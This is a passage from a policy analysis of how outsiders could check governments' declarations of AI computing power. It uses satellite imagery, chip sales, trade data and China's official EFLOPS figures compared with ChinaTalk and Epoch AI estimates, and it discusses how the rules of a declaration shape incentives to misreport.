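Estimating compute from power takes more guesswork, because satellites can't photograph the chips. Unless the company discloses the chip type, Epoch AI infers it from the owner's known purchases and the date the building opened. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei campus in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, has 170 megawatts for computing and, assuming the chips are Huawei Ascends, 81,000 H100e. At Colossus 2's ratio of compute to power, 170 megawatts would support at least 200,000 H100e, so guessing the wrong chips could cause a much larger error than miscounting the fans.

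Images also give some idea of whether a building is in use. In March 2026, there seemed to be water vapour above some of the cooling towers on one Horinger building. A newer building had cooling towers but no visible vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI didn't yet count it as operational. By May, some of its fans showed coloured streaks, a sign that they were turning, and cars were parked outside.

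A running fan doesn't show how many racks are full, so Epoch AI estimates this by multiplying Horinger's capacity by the area's reported occupancy rate, about 76 per cent. If local officials exaggerated that rate, the outside estimate would also be too high.

Outsiders can partly check declared compute against permits and power connections. In the United States, data centres normally need air quality permits for their diesel generators, and the permits list the number and size of the planned generators. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of each building's power capacity, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. Many governments don't publish permits, and the plans described in permits can change.

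### Comparing announcements with photographs

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a 2026 study from the Federation of American Scientists, tested how well satellite images could check companies' claims about known sites. The first case was a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the developer Khazna planned 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. The author, a trained imagery analyst, compared Khazna's announcements with eight satellite images taken from May 2024 to November 2025.

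Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before showed disturbed earth and the outline of the site. On 21 April 2025 it reported that the "steel structures" were complete. But an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and in August what appeared to be the steel was only nearing completion. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". It first announced that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but in April it gave December 2026 for an "initial project phase".

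The second case was the first Colossus data centre in Memphis, where the author identified and counted the equipment.

| Equipment | What images showed | What other records showed |
|---|---|---|
| Substations | Three, two of them about the same size | 8 MW and 142 MW in use, with another 150 MW on the way |
| Gas turbines, spring 2025 | 35 | Permits on offer for 15 |
| Gas turbines, October 2025 | 12 | Approval for 15 |

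An estimate based on the third substation's size correctly put its capacity at about 150 megawatts, though the local utility had already published its plans. Aerial photographs showed the 35 turbines, and the company began to dismantle the extra ones after public complaints. Epoch AI's cooling method gave a range of roughly 200 to 500 megawatts for a site with a published capacity of 300. An outsider could use that range to reject a claim of 1,000 megawatts, but not one of 400.

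The study is a useful demonstration, but it covers only two sites, both already well documented, and the author had worked on Epoch AI's database. The author thinks satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because the buildings can look too generic. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz had argued in late 2024 that images reveal little about the number or type of chips. The author concedes that images can't show what is indoors, but defends using them to track construction and broadly estimate capacity.

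An image can show that a declared data centre doesn't exist, but it can't confirm that a real one is full of chips. A government therefore takes a much greater risk by inventing a data centre at a named address than by exaggerating the number of chips in a real one.

### Following the chips

Outsiders can use chip sales as a check without having to find buildings. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many AI chips the major designers have sold, mainly from company earnings commentary, analysts' estimates and press reports. Epoch AI then assigns the chips to owners, but warns in its *FAQ* that the work relies heavily on the part of industry analysts' research that is public.

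In *How to Catch a GPU*, a July study of how states could enforce AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use this work to estimate how much compute could be hidden. Of 20.2 million AI chips, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is very loose, since a data centre with a million chips would be among the largest in the world.

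Manufacturers can sometimes trace individual machines. In November 2026, the Taiwanese company Gigabyte investigated AI servers with banned Nvidia chips that had reportedly turned up in Shanghai. It matched their serial numbers to shipments it had made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Star's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). The match doesn't show who moved the servers afterwards or how many others took the same route.

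Investigators can also compare a buyer's purchases with what its data centres hold. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg reporting which suggested that a Singaporean cloud company had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported from Nvidia. The other chips could be in storage or at another site, so the shortfall is a reason to investigate further but doesn't prove that they went to China.

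Counts of known cases give only a minimum for the number of diverted chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, searched six months of government records and counted only chips that the records or trade data explicitly mentioned. It concluded that its findings almost certainly understated the total.

AI models themselves can also provide evidence. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reported that researchers had found signs of the restricted Blackwell chips in Chinese models. If the researchers are right, Chinese developers had access to those chips. But the developers could have rented them in another country, and outsiders can't tell from the signs how many chips there were.

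### The gap in Malaysia's trade figures

When one country exports goods to another, both customs services usually record the shipment, so researchers can compare their figures. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* does this for servers, the machines that hold AI chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

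Small differences in how the two countries value goods can't explain the $3.2 billion gap. Smuggling would explain it well, because an exporter evading American controls has a reason to misdescribe the goods to Malaysia. This seems to have happened at least once. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes servers that someone had falsely declared as electrical components before sending them on to another Asian country. That shipment was worth less than half a per cent of the gap, so it shows that false export declarations occur but not how common they are.

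Two countries' trade figures can also disagree for innocent reasons. Customs services usually record imports by country of origin and exports by destination. If a Malaysian factory sends a server to a dealer in Hong Kong, who sells it on to Shanghai, Malaysia may record an export to Hong Kong while China records an import from Malaysia. The figures also don't show what was inside the servers. World Trade Atlas notes that customs categories are too broad to separate AI chips from ordinary processors and computers.

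Outsiders could test these explanations by comparing the two countries' records for other electronics that pass through the same ports. If those records agree and the ones for servers don't, different recording rules probably aren't the cause. Outsiders could also check whether the gap widened when the United States tightened its controls. On its own, the gap is good evidence that something unusual happened to the trade in servers, but weaker evidence of how many AI chips reached China.

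Even if the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of AI servers, it would represent 80,000 H100e at an assumed $40,000 each, or about 4 per cent of China's declared 1.9 million. The gap also doesn't show that China under-declared. The larger figure came from China's own customs service, so the servers weren't hidden from Beijing, and the ministry may have included them in its total.

Customs data are more useful when combined with other sources. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a database that uses both customs records and domestic production to estimate how the world's AI chips are spread among countries. The database's figures for domestically produced chips are likely to be its weakest.

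### How much is visible now

Outsiders can locate a much larger share of the world's AI compute than they could a year ago. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (Epoch AI, November 2025) covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million H100 equivalents, roughly 15 per cent of the world total. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent.

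The other 54 per cent isn't necessarily hidden. Epoch AI focuses on the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. Many data centres below 100 megawatts are missing from the database because nobody has looked into them yet. Even when Epoch AI has located a site, it doesn't always know who uses the chips.

The width of the interval matters more for checking declarations. Suppose outsiders had the same coverage of a single country and had found 46 units of compute there. Their best estimate of the total would be 100 units, but the total would be only 58 if they had found 79 per cent of it, and 153 if they had found 30 per cent. A government that held 100 units could therefore declare anything from 58 to 153, understating its compute by about two fifths or overstating it by about half, and outsiders would have no strong grounds to call the figure false.

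Coverage of a secretive country is likely to be worse than the world average. The Federal Reserve (2026) counts only verified Chinese systems and advises readers to treat the result as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. Outsiders can use a lower bound to detect a declaration that falls below it, but not to detect an inflated one.

### How small a site outsiders can find

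Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outsiders can still find most data centres of about 10,000 H100e if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. A site with 10,000 H100e draws roughly 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant, which look out of place on a building that may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 3 per cent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. At 1,000 H100e, the cooling equipment looks much like that of a hospital or supermarket.

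Looking for smaller sites also means searching more places. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

The evidence for the threshold is thin. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their figure rests on a single analysis, in which a program by Joshua Clymer searched satellite images for data centres. The program detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. This shows that outsiders can detect sites of that size, but not that smaller ones are undetectable, and intelligence agencies may do better than public research.

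Koopmanschap and Barten also caution that researchers have barely studied active concealment. They wouldn't rule out undiscovered sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e if a state were hiding its data centres, although they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

Satellites detect cooling, not chips, so the threshold is better expressed as 10 megawatts than as 10,000 H100e. Ten megawatts supports about 4,800 H100e at Horinger's ratio of compute to power and about 12,000 at Colossus 2's. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site that holds 10,000 H100e today could hold about 41,000 in three years. This is one reason they prefer to track the chips themselves.

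### Which misreport is easier to catch

Whether outsiders can detect a misreport depends on its size and on how open the country is. Here, an open country lists its sites, publishes permits and allows visits, while a closed country publishes a single total and admits nobody. The table gives a rough judgment of what outsiders would probably catch.

| Compute misreported | Open country | Closed country |
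|---|---|---|
| 1 million H100e across large sites | Both directions | Under-declaration, eventually |
| 100,000 H100e at one site | Both, but over-declaration sooner | Neither, though they may find a hidden site |
| 5,000 H100e at one site | Over-declaration | Neither |

In a country that outsiders can visit freely, a visitor can discover that a declared data centre of any size does not exist. Outsiders would probably also find a large concealed data centre through its permits, its power connection or its neighbours' complaints. Only small concealed sites have a good chance of escaping notice, so overstating compute is riskier than understating it.

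In the closed country, understating compute may be riskier than inflating it if the misstatement is very large. Satellites can photograph a big data centre whether or not the government admits it exists. Finding one doesn't prove the declaration is false, because the government can reply that its total already included that site. But if outsiders find enough sites, the combined compute of those sites will exceed the declared total. To refute an inflated total, outsiders would need a reliable maximum for the compute the country could have made, bought or smuggled, and they are unlikely to have one for a country that makes its own chips.

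Few countries are completely closed. Epoch AI based its forecast of when another Horinger building would open partly on a local government announcement that the building had passed a completion step. Local officials who want credit for their projects may publish evidence that their central government has understated its compute.

Catching a state in a lie also doesn't reveal the true total. Suppose a country leaves 38 sites out of its declared list, each with 10,000 H100e. If outsiders have an independent 10 per cent chance of finding each one, they are 98 per cent likely to find at least one, but on average they will find fewer than four. They would know that the declaration was incomplete, but their count would still be missing about 340,000 H100e.

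## China's official compute figure against outside estimates

China's published total for national compute is close to the estimates of several outside groups. A much lower or higher figure would have suggested that China was understating or inflating its compute. Whether the total looks slightly low or slightly high depends on which chips the government counts.

### The official series

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology put China's intelligent computing capacity at 788 EFLOPS in June 2025 (Huanqiu, *2025中国算力大会*, 2025) and 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of that year (Xinhua, *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025*, 2026). It announced 1,882 EFLOPS for March 2026 and 2,185 for June (CCTV News, *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots, and Next-Generation Communications*, 2026). The latest total, for the end of September, is 2,592 EFLOPS. *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*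 (Zhou and Zhao, 2026) gives year-on-year growth of 146 per cent, which implies about 1,054 EFLOPS in September 2025.

| End of | EFLOPS | Million H100e | EFLOPS added in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.80 | – |
| September 2025 | 1,054 | 1.07 | 266 |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 | 536 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.90 | 292 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 | 303 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.62 | 407 |

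The ministry wants 9,800 EFLOPS, or about 9.9 million H100e, by 2030, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). Meeting that target requires growth of only 44 per cent a year from the end of 2025. At the latest reported growth rate, China would get there by the spring of 2028. So although the ministry both sets the target and counts the progress, it has little need to inflate the count to meet it.

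A second agency, the National Data Administration, publishes its own figures. In August 2025 its head gave a figure of 780 EFLOPS, close to the ministry's, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025). The gap was larger a year later. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that the head of the National Institute of Data Development gave 2,400 EFLOPS for the end of June 2026, 215 more than the ministry gave for the same date. *China plans to quadruple computing power for AI* reports that the National Data Administration then announced about 2,450 for July. Most of the apparent 12 per cent growth between the ministry's June figure and the administration's July figure comes from switching agencies.

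The two agencies' totals for June differ by about 217,000 H100e, or 10 per cent of the ministry's figure. If Chinese officials can't agree more closely than that, outsiders can't expect to detect a smaller bias. The gap is also mildly reassuring, because a government making up its total could easily have both agencies announce the same figure.

The largest increase in the table came in the last quarter of 2025, when the total rose by half in three months. China may have switched on that much hardware, or the ministry may have counted centres that it had missed in earlier quarters. In January 2025 the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization passed on the ministry's instructions for a survey of 2024 computing resources (*上海市经济信息化委关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知*, 2025). Companies had one week to register every computing centre with more than 100 standard racks and update its details.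 A similar survey a year later, if the ministry ran one, would have added missed centres to the year-end total.

### The leap from 90 to 748

The official figures for intelligent computing appear to jump more than eightfold in three months. China Daily's *China charging ahead in computing power* (2025) gave the ministry's total for all kinds of computing at the end of 2024 as 280 EFLOPS, including 90 EFLOPS of intelligent computing. People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (2025) gave the ministry's figure for intelligent computing alone in the first quarter of 2025 as 748 EFLOPS.

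If the two figures were comparable, China would have added 658 EFLOPS in a quarter, or about 665,000 H100e at FP16. That is far more than the total of about 460,000 H100e in AI chips that ChinaTalk estimates China had legally imported since 2020.

A change of precision explains nearly all of the jump. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) specifies that the 280 EFLOPS are at FP32, the 32-bit format that the Beijing government also used in its definition of data-centre compute. The agency's next yearly report gives 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025 and specifies FP16, according to Huanqiu. The ministry announced the same 1,590 and reported growth of 177 per cent between June 2025 and June 2026. That matches the increase from 788 to 2,185, so the ministry must regard those two figures as comparable. The 748 is only slightly below the 788 of three months later, so it is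 almost certainly at FP16 too.

The newspaper article that reported the 748 EFLOPS also described it as 35 per cent of the country's total computing power. Taken literally, this implies a total of about 2,140 EFLOPS, more than seven times the 280 of three months before. But 35 per cent of 280 is 98, a believable step up from 90. The writers probably combined a percentage calculated at FP32 with a figure of 748 calculated at FP16.

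Chip sales give a rough check on the official figures. By ChinaTalk's count, Nvidia legally sold China about 319,000 A100s and A800s, 116,000 H800s and 1.5 million H20s. At Nvidia's rated speeds, these chips would total about 80 EFLOPS at FP32 and 436 at FP16, or most of the official 90 and more than half of the official 748. The match isn't exact, since the official figure rose 8.3-fold from FP32 to FP16 and the chips' combined speed rises only 5.5-fold. But the ratio between the two formats varies a lot by chip, and is about 3.4 for an H20 and 15 for an H800.

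Another estimate shows no leap. Gu reported that International Data Corporation and Inspur put China's intelligent computing capacity at 725.3 EFLOPS for 2024. That is only 3 per cent below the ministry's figure for the first quarter of 2025.

FP16 is the more sensible unit for AI chips, so officials had a good reason to adopt it besides the larger number it gave them. The National Data Administration states the precision in its yearly reports, so a careful reader can discover the change. But the ministry's announcements usually reach the public as a number of EFLOPS without the precision, and anyone who compares the 90 EFLOPS figure with the 748 EFLOPS figure will greatly overestimate how fast China's compute is growing.

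It could happen again if officials restated the total at FP8. Chinese industry is already moving toward FP8. In August 2025 DeepSeek announced a model that uses a version of FP8 designed for the next generation of Chinese chips, according to the Henan government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025).

### Counting the chips

ChinaTalk published the most detailed outside estimate in April 2026. The analyst Aqib Zakaria added up the compute China could have obtained through every route, and the result was given with 90 per cent ranges.

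| Source of compute | Central estimate, H100e | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Compute rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| All four | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Zakaria is most confident about legal imports, because the sellers are public companies and their filings reveal much of what China bought. The 1.5 million H20s make up most of these chips but less than half of the compute, since each has only about 15 per cent of an H100's peak speed. (They have plenty of memory bandwidth, so they are better at running models than this suggests.)

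Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the Chinese-made compute, with about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 of the faster 910Cs. Most of the rest comes from smaller companies such as Alibaba's chip unit, Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin. Zakaria is unsure how to convert some of these chips into H100 equivalents, or whether they reach their advertised speeds.

For smuggled chips, Zakaria started from an estimate for 2024 by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank. He then simulated 2025 by drawing each uncertain input at random from a plausible range, adding up the result, and repeating this 200,000 times. While Zakaria was working on the simulation, American prosecutors accused people at the server company Supermicro of diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware. Including that one case raised the central estimate for 2025 by 30 per cent, from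 240,000 to 312,000 H100e, so the estimate is clearly fragile.

The figure for compute rented abroad is the largest and the least certain. Its biggest component is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle operates and ByteDance uses. Zakaria also applied a multiplier for undiscovered arrangements, which is reasonable but necessarily a guess.

### Working back from demand

Zakaria's colleague Nick Corvino approached the question from the other end, by estimating how much compute China's AI services need. They compared results only after both had finished, and both had arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. In ChinaTalk, Corvino describes the calculation roughly as follows:

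237,000 H100e busy answering users ÷ 55% utilisation ≈ 431,000
431,000 + 128,000 for training ≈ 558,000
558,000 ÷ 20% ≈ 2.8 million

The 558,000 is meant to be the fewest chips that could do the work. The last step assumes that these are 20 per cent of all the chips, to account for others such as those in transit, in new clusters that are still starting up, or in reserve. Corvino considers anything from 10 to 30 per cent plausible, which gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. The match with Zakaria's total therefore depends on the choice of 20 per cent, since 25 per cent would have given 2.2 million.

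The last step may also contain a mistake. Corvino defines the 20 per cent as the share of all China's chips that are doing anything at a given moment. But the 558,000 already includes idle chips, because of the earlier division by 55 per cent. The number of busy chips would be 237,000 plus an average of about 34,000 for training, and dividing that total of 271,000 by 20 per cent gives only 1.4 million. If the 20 per cent instead means the share of chips in active service, the original calculation stands. Either way, the calculation is too sensitive to its assumptions to give Zakaria's count much support.

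### How many chips smugglers moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher central estimate of smuggled compute than Zakaria does, at 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI thinks smuggled chips make up about a third of China's total.

Its researchers combined two estimates. For the first, they listed cases from indictments and news investigations in which chips had reportedly left the legal supply chain, totaling about 282,000 H100e. They reduced this total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a central estimate of about 530,000 H100e. For the second, they multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each was likely to sell, which gave a central estimate of about 700,000 H100e.

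The estimate of diverted compute depends most on the detection rate. Epoch AI's central guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that investigators have noticed a quarter of the diverted compute, but it can't rule out 10 or 80 per cent. Known cases add up to 282,000 H100e. Before any reduction for false allegations, that would imply a total of about 350,000 H100e if the rate were 80 per cent, and 2.8 million if it were 10 per cent.

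The ranges of the Epoch AI and ChinaTalk estimates overlap substantially, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two were independent. Both drew on the same think tank's work on smuggling, and Zakaria took many of ChinaTalk's figures for legal imports and Huawei's chips from Epoch AI. An error in the shared data would affect both estimates.

### The comparison

China's official total for the end of 2025 converts to about 1.6 million H100e. It presumably excludes compute that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia or the United States, so the fair comparison is with chips inside China, which Zakaria estimates at about 1.8 million H100e.

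The gap of 0.2 million is well within the error. If the errors in Zakaria's three domestic categories are independent, the 90 per cent range for their sum is roughly 1.4 to 2.7 million. (ChinaTalk compares chips at 8-bit precision and the official total is at FP16, but this makes little difference, since most of these chips, like the H100, run about twice as fast at 8 bits.)

Whether the official figure looks low or high depends mainly on whether it includes smuggled chips.

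| Chips inside China, million H100e | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Without smuggled chips | 1.36 | about 1.2 |
| With smuggled chips | 1.82 | about 1.9 |

The official 1.61 million is almost exactly halfway between ChinaTalk's two figures. It is about 12 per cent lower than Zakaria would expect if the ministry counts smuggled chips, and 18 per cent higher if the ministry leaves them out. By Epoch AI's figures, the official total is also too low in the first case and too high in the second.

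The comparison also depends on the date. For June 2025, Zakaria's figures imply roughly 1.2 million H100e inside China, assuming that half of the Chinese-made chips and half of that year's smuggled chips had arrived by then. The ministry reported the equivalent of 0.8 million, a third less. Anyone comparing the two figures that summer might have concluded that China was under-declaring, but most of the evidence for that would have been gone six months later.

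Delays probably explain part of the gap. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that sellers usually record a sale when they deliver the hardware, often to a company that assembles servers, and that it can take weeks or months more to get the chips running. Zakaria also didn't subtract chips that had failed. A count of the chips China has acquired should therefore be somewhat higher than an honest count of those in working data centres. If a tenth of the 1.8 million were broken or not yet installed, the gap at the end of 2025 would almost disappear.

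Nobody has checked the later totals in a comparable way. Between December 2025 and September 2026, the ministry added about a million H100e to its figure, more than Zakaria's estimate for all the AI chips that Chinese companies had ever made. The increase may well be accurate, because China's industry is growing quickly and its access to foreign chips has changed several times, but the agreement at the end of 2025 can't be used to check it.

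### Why agreement doesn't prove honesty

The comparison is more informative because the estimates were made separately from the official total. The ministry announced its figure of 1,590 EFLOPS in January 2026, three months before ChinaTalk published, so it couldn't have copied ChinaTalk's estimates. Neither ChinaTalk analyst used the official figure. If Beijing had reported double or half the real total, the comparison would probably have shown it.

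Zakaria's range of 1.4 to 2.7 million H100e is too wide to reveal smaller distortions. The ministry could have declared anything from about 1,400 to 2,700 EFLOPS without clearly contradicting it. Two large errors could also cancel out. Suppose the ministry left out all 452,000 H100e of smuggled chips, and companies, cities and provinces each exaggerated the rest by just under 6 per cent as they passed the figures up to Beijing. The total would match the announced 1.6 million H100e and be nearly right, despite containing both kinds of misreporting that this comparison is supposed to detect.

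It is also unclear what the ministry counts. The Shanghai notice defines a standard rack as 2.5 kilowatts, so the 100-rack threshold is 250 kilowatts. That is about 120 H100e at the compute-to-power ratio Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's Horinger campus. Leaving out centres below the threshold wouldn't change the total much unless there were thousands of them. The notice doesn't mention smuggled chips, which matter much more to the total.

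The notice was addressed to companies that run data centres. The armed forces and intelligence agencies seem unlikely to fill in the same online form, though the ministry might add their compute separately or include the commercial centres they rent. Zakaria's count, which starts from chip sales, would include military chips without identifying them. A military stock of 100,000 H100e missing from the ministry's figure would explain half of the gap at the end of 2025, but many other things could explain it too.

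Rented compute makes the largest difference. As a measure of what Chinese developers can use, the official figure falls more than 40 per cent short of Zakaria's 2.8 million. The ministry has an innocent reason to leave out machines in other countries, and most governments would probably do the same. But the exclusion also omits the compute that Washington could most easily cut off, so a government that wanted to avoid drawing attention to that compute would choose the same definition.

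Other official statistics can't settle whether the declared total is accurate. Huanqiu reported that China had 13.73 million standard racks in use at the end of 2025, which at 2.5 kilowatts each is about 34 gigawatts. At Horinger's ratio, the declared 1.6 million H100e would need about 3.4 gigawatts, so the racks have enough power for that total but also for twice as much. The ministry also reported 52 facilities with more than 10,000 accelerators each by June 2026, which implies at least 520,000 accelerators. If all of them were as slow as a Huawei 910B, they would amount to roughly 175,000 H100e, or 8 per cent of the declared total for that month.

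### How many chips did Huawei make?

Outside estimates of Huawei's output differ from each other by more than the official total differs from ChinaTalk's. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would be able to make only 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had recently given the same number for China's total output of advanced chips. But the Wall Street Journal had reported that Huawei would deliver more than 800,000 Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs in 2025, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China's Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025).

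Part of the disagreement may come from definitions. Kessler was talking about what Huawei could make, and the newspaper about what it would deliver, which could include chips from stock or chips assembled from parts acquired earlier. A 910C also contains two pieces of processor silicon, so counting those pieces would give up to twice the number of finished chips. These differences could explain a good deal, but it isn't obvious that they account for a factor of four.

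Zakaria's count of 1.25 million Ascends since the start of 2024 fits the newspaper's figure much better. If Huawei made only 200,000 in 2025, it would have had to make more than a million in 2024, which nobody suggests. If the count is instead 600,000 chips too high, correcting it would remove about 200,000 H100e if the excess chips were all 910Bs, or about 460,000 if they were all 910Cs. The total for chips inside China would fall from 1.8 million H100e to between 1.4 and 1.6 million. The official figure, which otherwise looks slightly low, would then be somewhere between accurate and 19 per cent too high, even if it included smuggled chips.

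### What the estimators stood to gain

Lutnick and Kessler worked for the department that runs the export controls. According to a Bloomberg report that TrendForce summarised, Lutnick presented the low figure as clear evidence that the controls were slowing China down. Kessler gave the figure while answering lawmakers who were worried that China was gaining ground. But he also warned them against a "false sense of security" and said China was catching up quickly, which suggests he wasn't only trying to claim success. Officials may also have had classified information that supported the low figure.

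Huawei benefits from a high figure because customers who doubt it can deliver may look for Nvidia chips instead. If the 800,000 figure came from Huawei or its suppliers, it could have been an ambition as much as a forecast.

ChinaTalk's interest is less direct. Zakaria argues that the United States should require cloud companies to identify their customers, and a very large, very uncertain figure for rented compute supports that argument. But Zakaria published the code and warned that the total was probably right only to within a factor of ten. Epoch AI has no obvious reason to prefer a high or a low estimate of smuggling, but it relies partly on prosecutors, who have a reason to make a scheme sound large. In the Supermicro case, they allege that the defendants sent $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, but explicitly claim that only $510 million of them reached China. Epoch AI allowed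 for this by assuming that between half and all of the hardware arrived.

Inspur sells AI servers, so it has an interest in making the Chinese market look large and fast-growing. Yet in February 2025 it and International Data Corporation forecast only 1,037 EFLOPS for that year, about a third less than the ministry eventually announced. The gap is weak evidence that the ministry exaggerated, because the forecast came eleven months before the ministry's count and before the surge in demand that followed DeepSeek's success had shown up in orders for new data centres.

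## How the rules of a declaration change the incentives

Governments that agree to exchange compute figures have to settle what a declaration contains, who reads it and what the readers may do in response. In the toy model, the size of a misreport depended on what a state gains or loses when others believe it has one more unit of compute (m), the chance that someone catches a false figure (p) and the severity of the penalty (k). Inspections raise p, which makes a misreport smaller but can't change its direction. Rules about who reads a declaration and what they may do in response change m, so they can make a state switch from under-declaring to over-declaring.

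### What to count

Negotiators could start with a fixed list of chip models and a rated speed for each, all at the same numerical precision. Governments would declare how many chips of each model they had, and anyone could calculate the total. Governments could then no longer choose whichever definition of compute gave the total they wanted. To change the total, a government would have to declare chips that don't exist or leave some out, and inspectors can catch both.

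The ratings don't have to be very accurate. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 until February 2026, counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although a bomber could carry 16 to 20. Neither country usually kept nuclear weapons on its bombers, so inspectors would have found nothing to count, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The rule made the totals too low, but bombers are easy to count, and neither side could gain by lying about what each one carried. Russia last declared 1,549 warheads, in September 2022, while an outside estimate for early 2025 that ignored the rule was about 1,720, according to the association's *Arms Control and Proliferation Profile*.

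A rule like this encourages states to buy the chips it undercounts. Nvidia's H20 runs AI models better than its peak speed suggests, so a state that wanted a small total could buy H20s and declare them honestly. The list would also need new chips every year, and states could dispute each addition because it would raise some countries' totals more than others'.

Negotiators must also decide which country declares a chip. Suppose 100,000 chips in Malaysia belong to an American company and serve a Chinese developer. If the user's country declares them, China has a strong reason to leave them out, because Washington could cut off the rental. Inspectors also couldn't tell from the hardware who was renting it. If the owner's country declares them, inspectors can check the declaration against company accounts, but chips that belong to shell companies may go uncounted. If the host country declares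 them, inspectors need permission from only one government, but a host that wants more data centres may prefer a high figure.

Counting by territory is probably the easiest rule to check, but it doesn't show who can use the compute. Chinese companies, for example, rent about a million H100e abroad, according to ChinaTalk's central estimate. Host countries could reduce this problem by naming each site's owner and largest tenants, which other governments could compare with their own companies' records.

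### How much detail

A government that has declared only a national total can claim that the total already includes any data centre outsiders find. If it has declared a list of sites, the discovery of one unlisted site proves that the declaration was incomplete. A list therefore makes under-declaration riskier, even if satellite detection doesn't improve. It also makes over-declaration riskier, because the government must give a location for every nonexistent chip it declares.

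The cost is that a list would also expose sensitive sites and smuggled chips, which gives a state more reason to omit them.

Declaring a range lets a government keep its exact figure secret without lying, but gives it a strong incentive to lie when that figure is near the edge of a range. Suppose the permitted ranges are 0 to 10 units and 10 to 30 units, where a unit is 100,000 H100e, and readers assume the midpoint. A state with 11 units that wants to look harmless can understate its total by just over 1 unit and lower readers' estimates from 20 to 5. A state with 20 units would have to understate its total by at least 10 for the same effect. Negotiators could remove the fixed edges by letting each government choose any range 20 units wide that contains its true figure. Governments would then place the range as high or as low as suited them, but they wouldn't have to lie.

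### Who reads it, and when

Publishing a declaration puts it in front of investors, voters and officials who want promotion, most of whom reward a large number. A confidential exchange weakens this incentive to inflate, but it can make understatement worse. The state in the earlier example held 20 units, lost 3 for each extra unit its foreign supplier believed it had, and gained 1 for each extra unit investors believed it had. It would declare 16 units publicly, but only 14 if it declared to the supplier alone.

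Confidentiality also keeps declarations from researchers and journalists who might notice a mistake. If this lowered the chance of detection from 25 to 20 per cent, the declared amount would fall further, to 12.5.

Under New START, the United States and Russia gave each other detailed data in private, and the totals became public. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War* reported after one exchange in 2022 that the United States had 1,515 deployed warheads and Russia had 1,474. A government that shares an accurate list in private has less freedom to exaggerate in public, because its rival could contradict it.

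When governments declare in turn, the second also has a reason to match the first's figure. If the first announces 20 units of compute, a second government that has 17 may claim 20 to look equal, and one that has 23 may claim 20 to avoid alarm. If both governments declare at the same time, neither can do this. A neutral third party could hold both figures in sealed envelopes and open them together.

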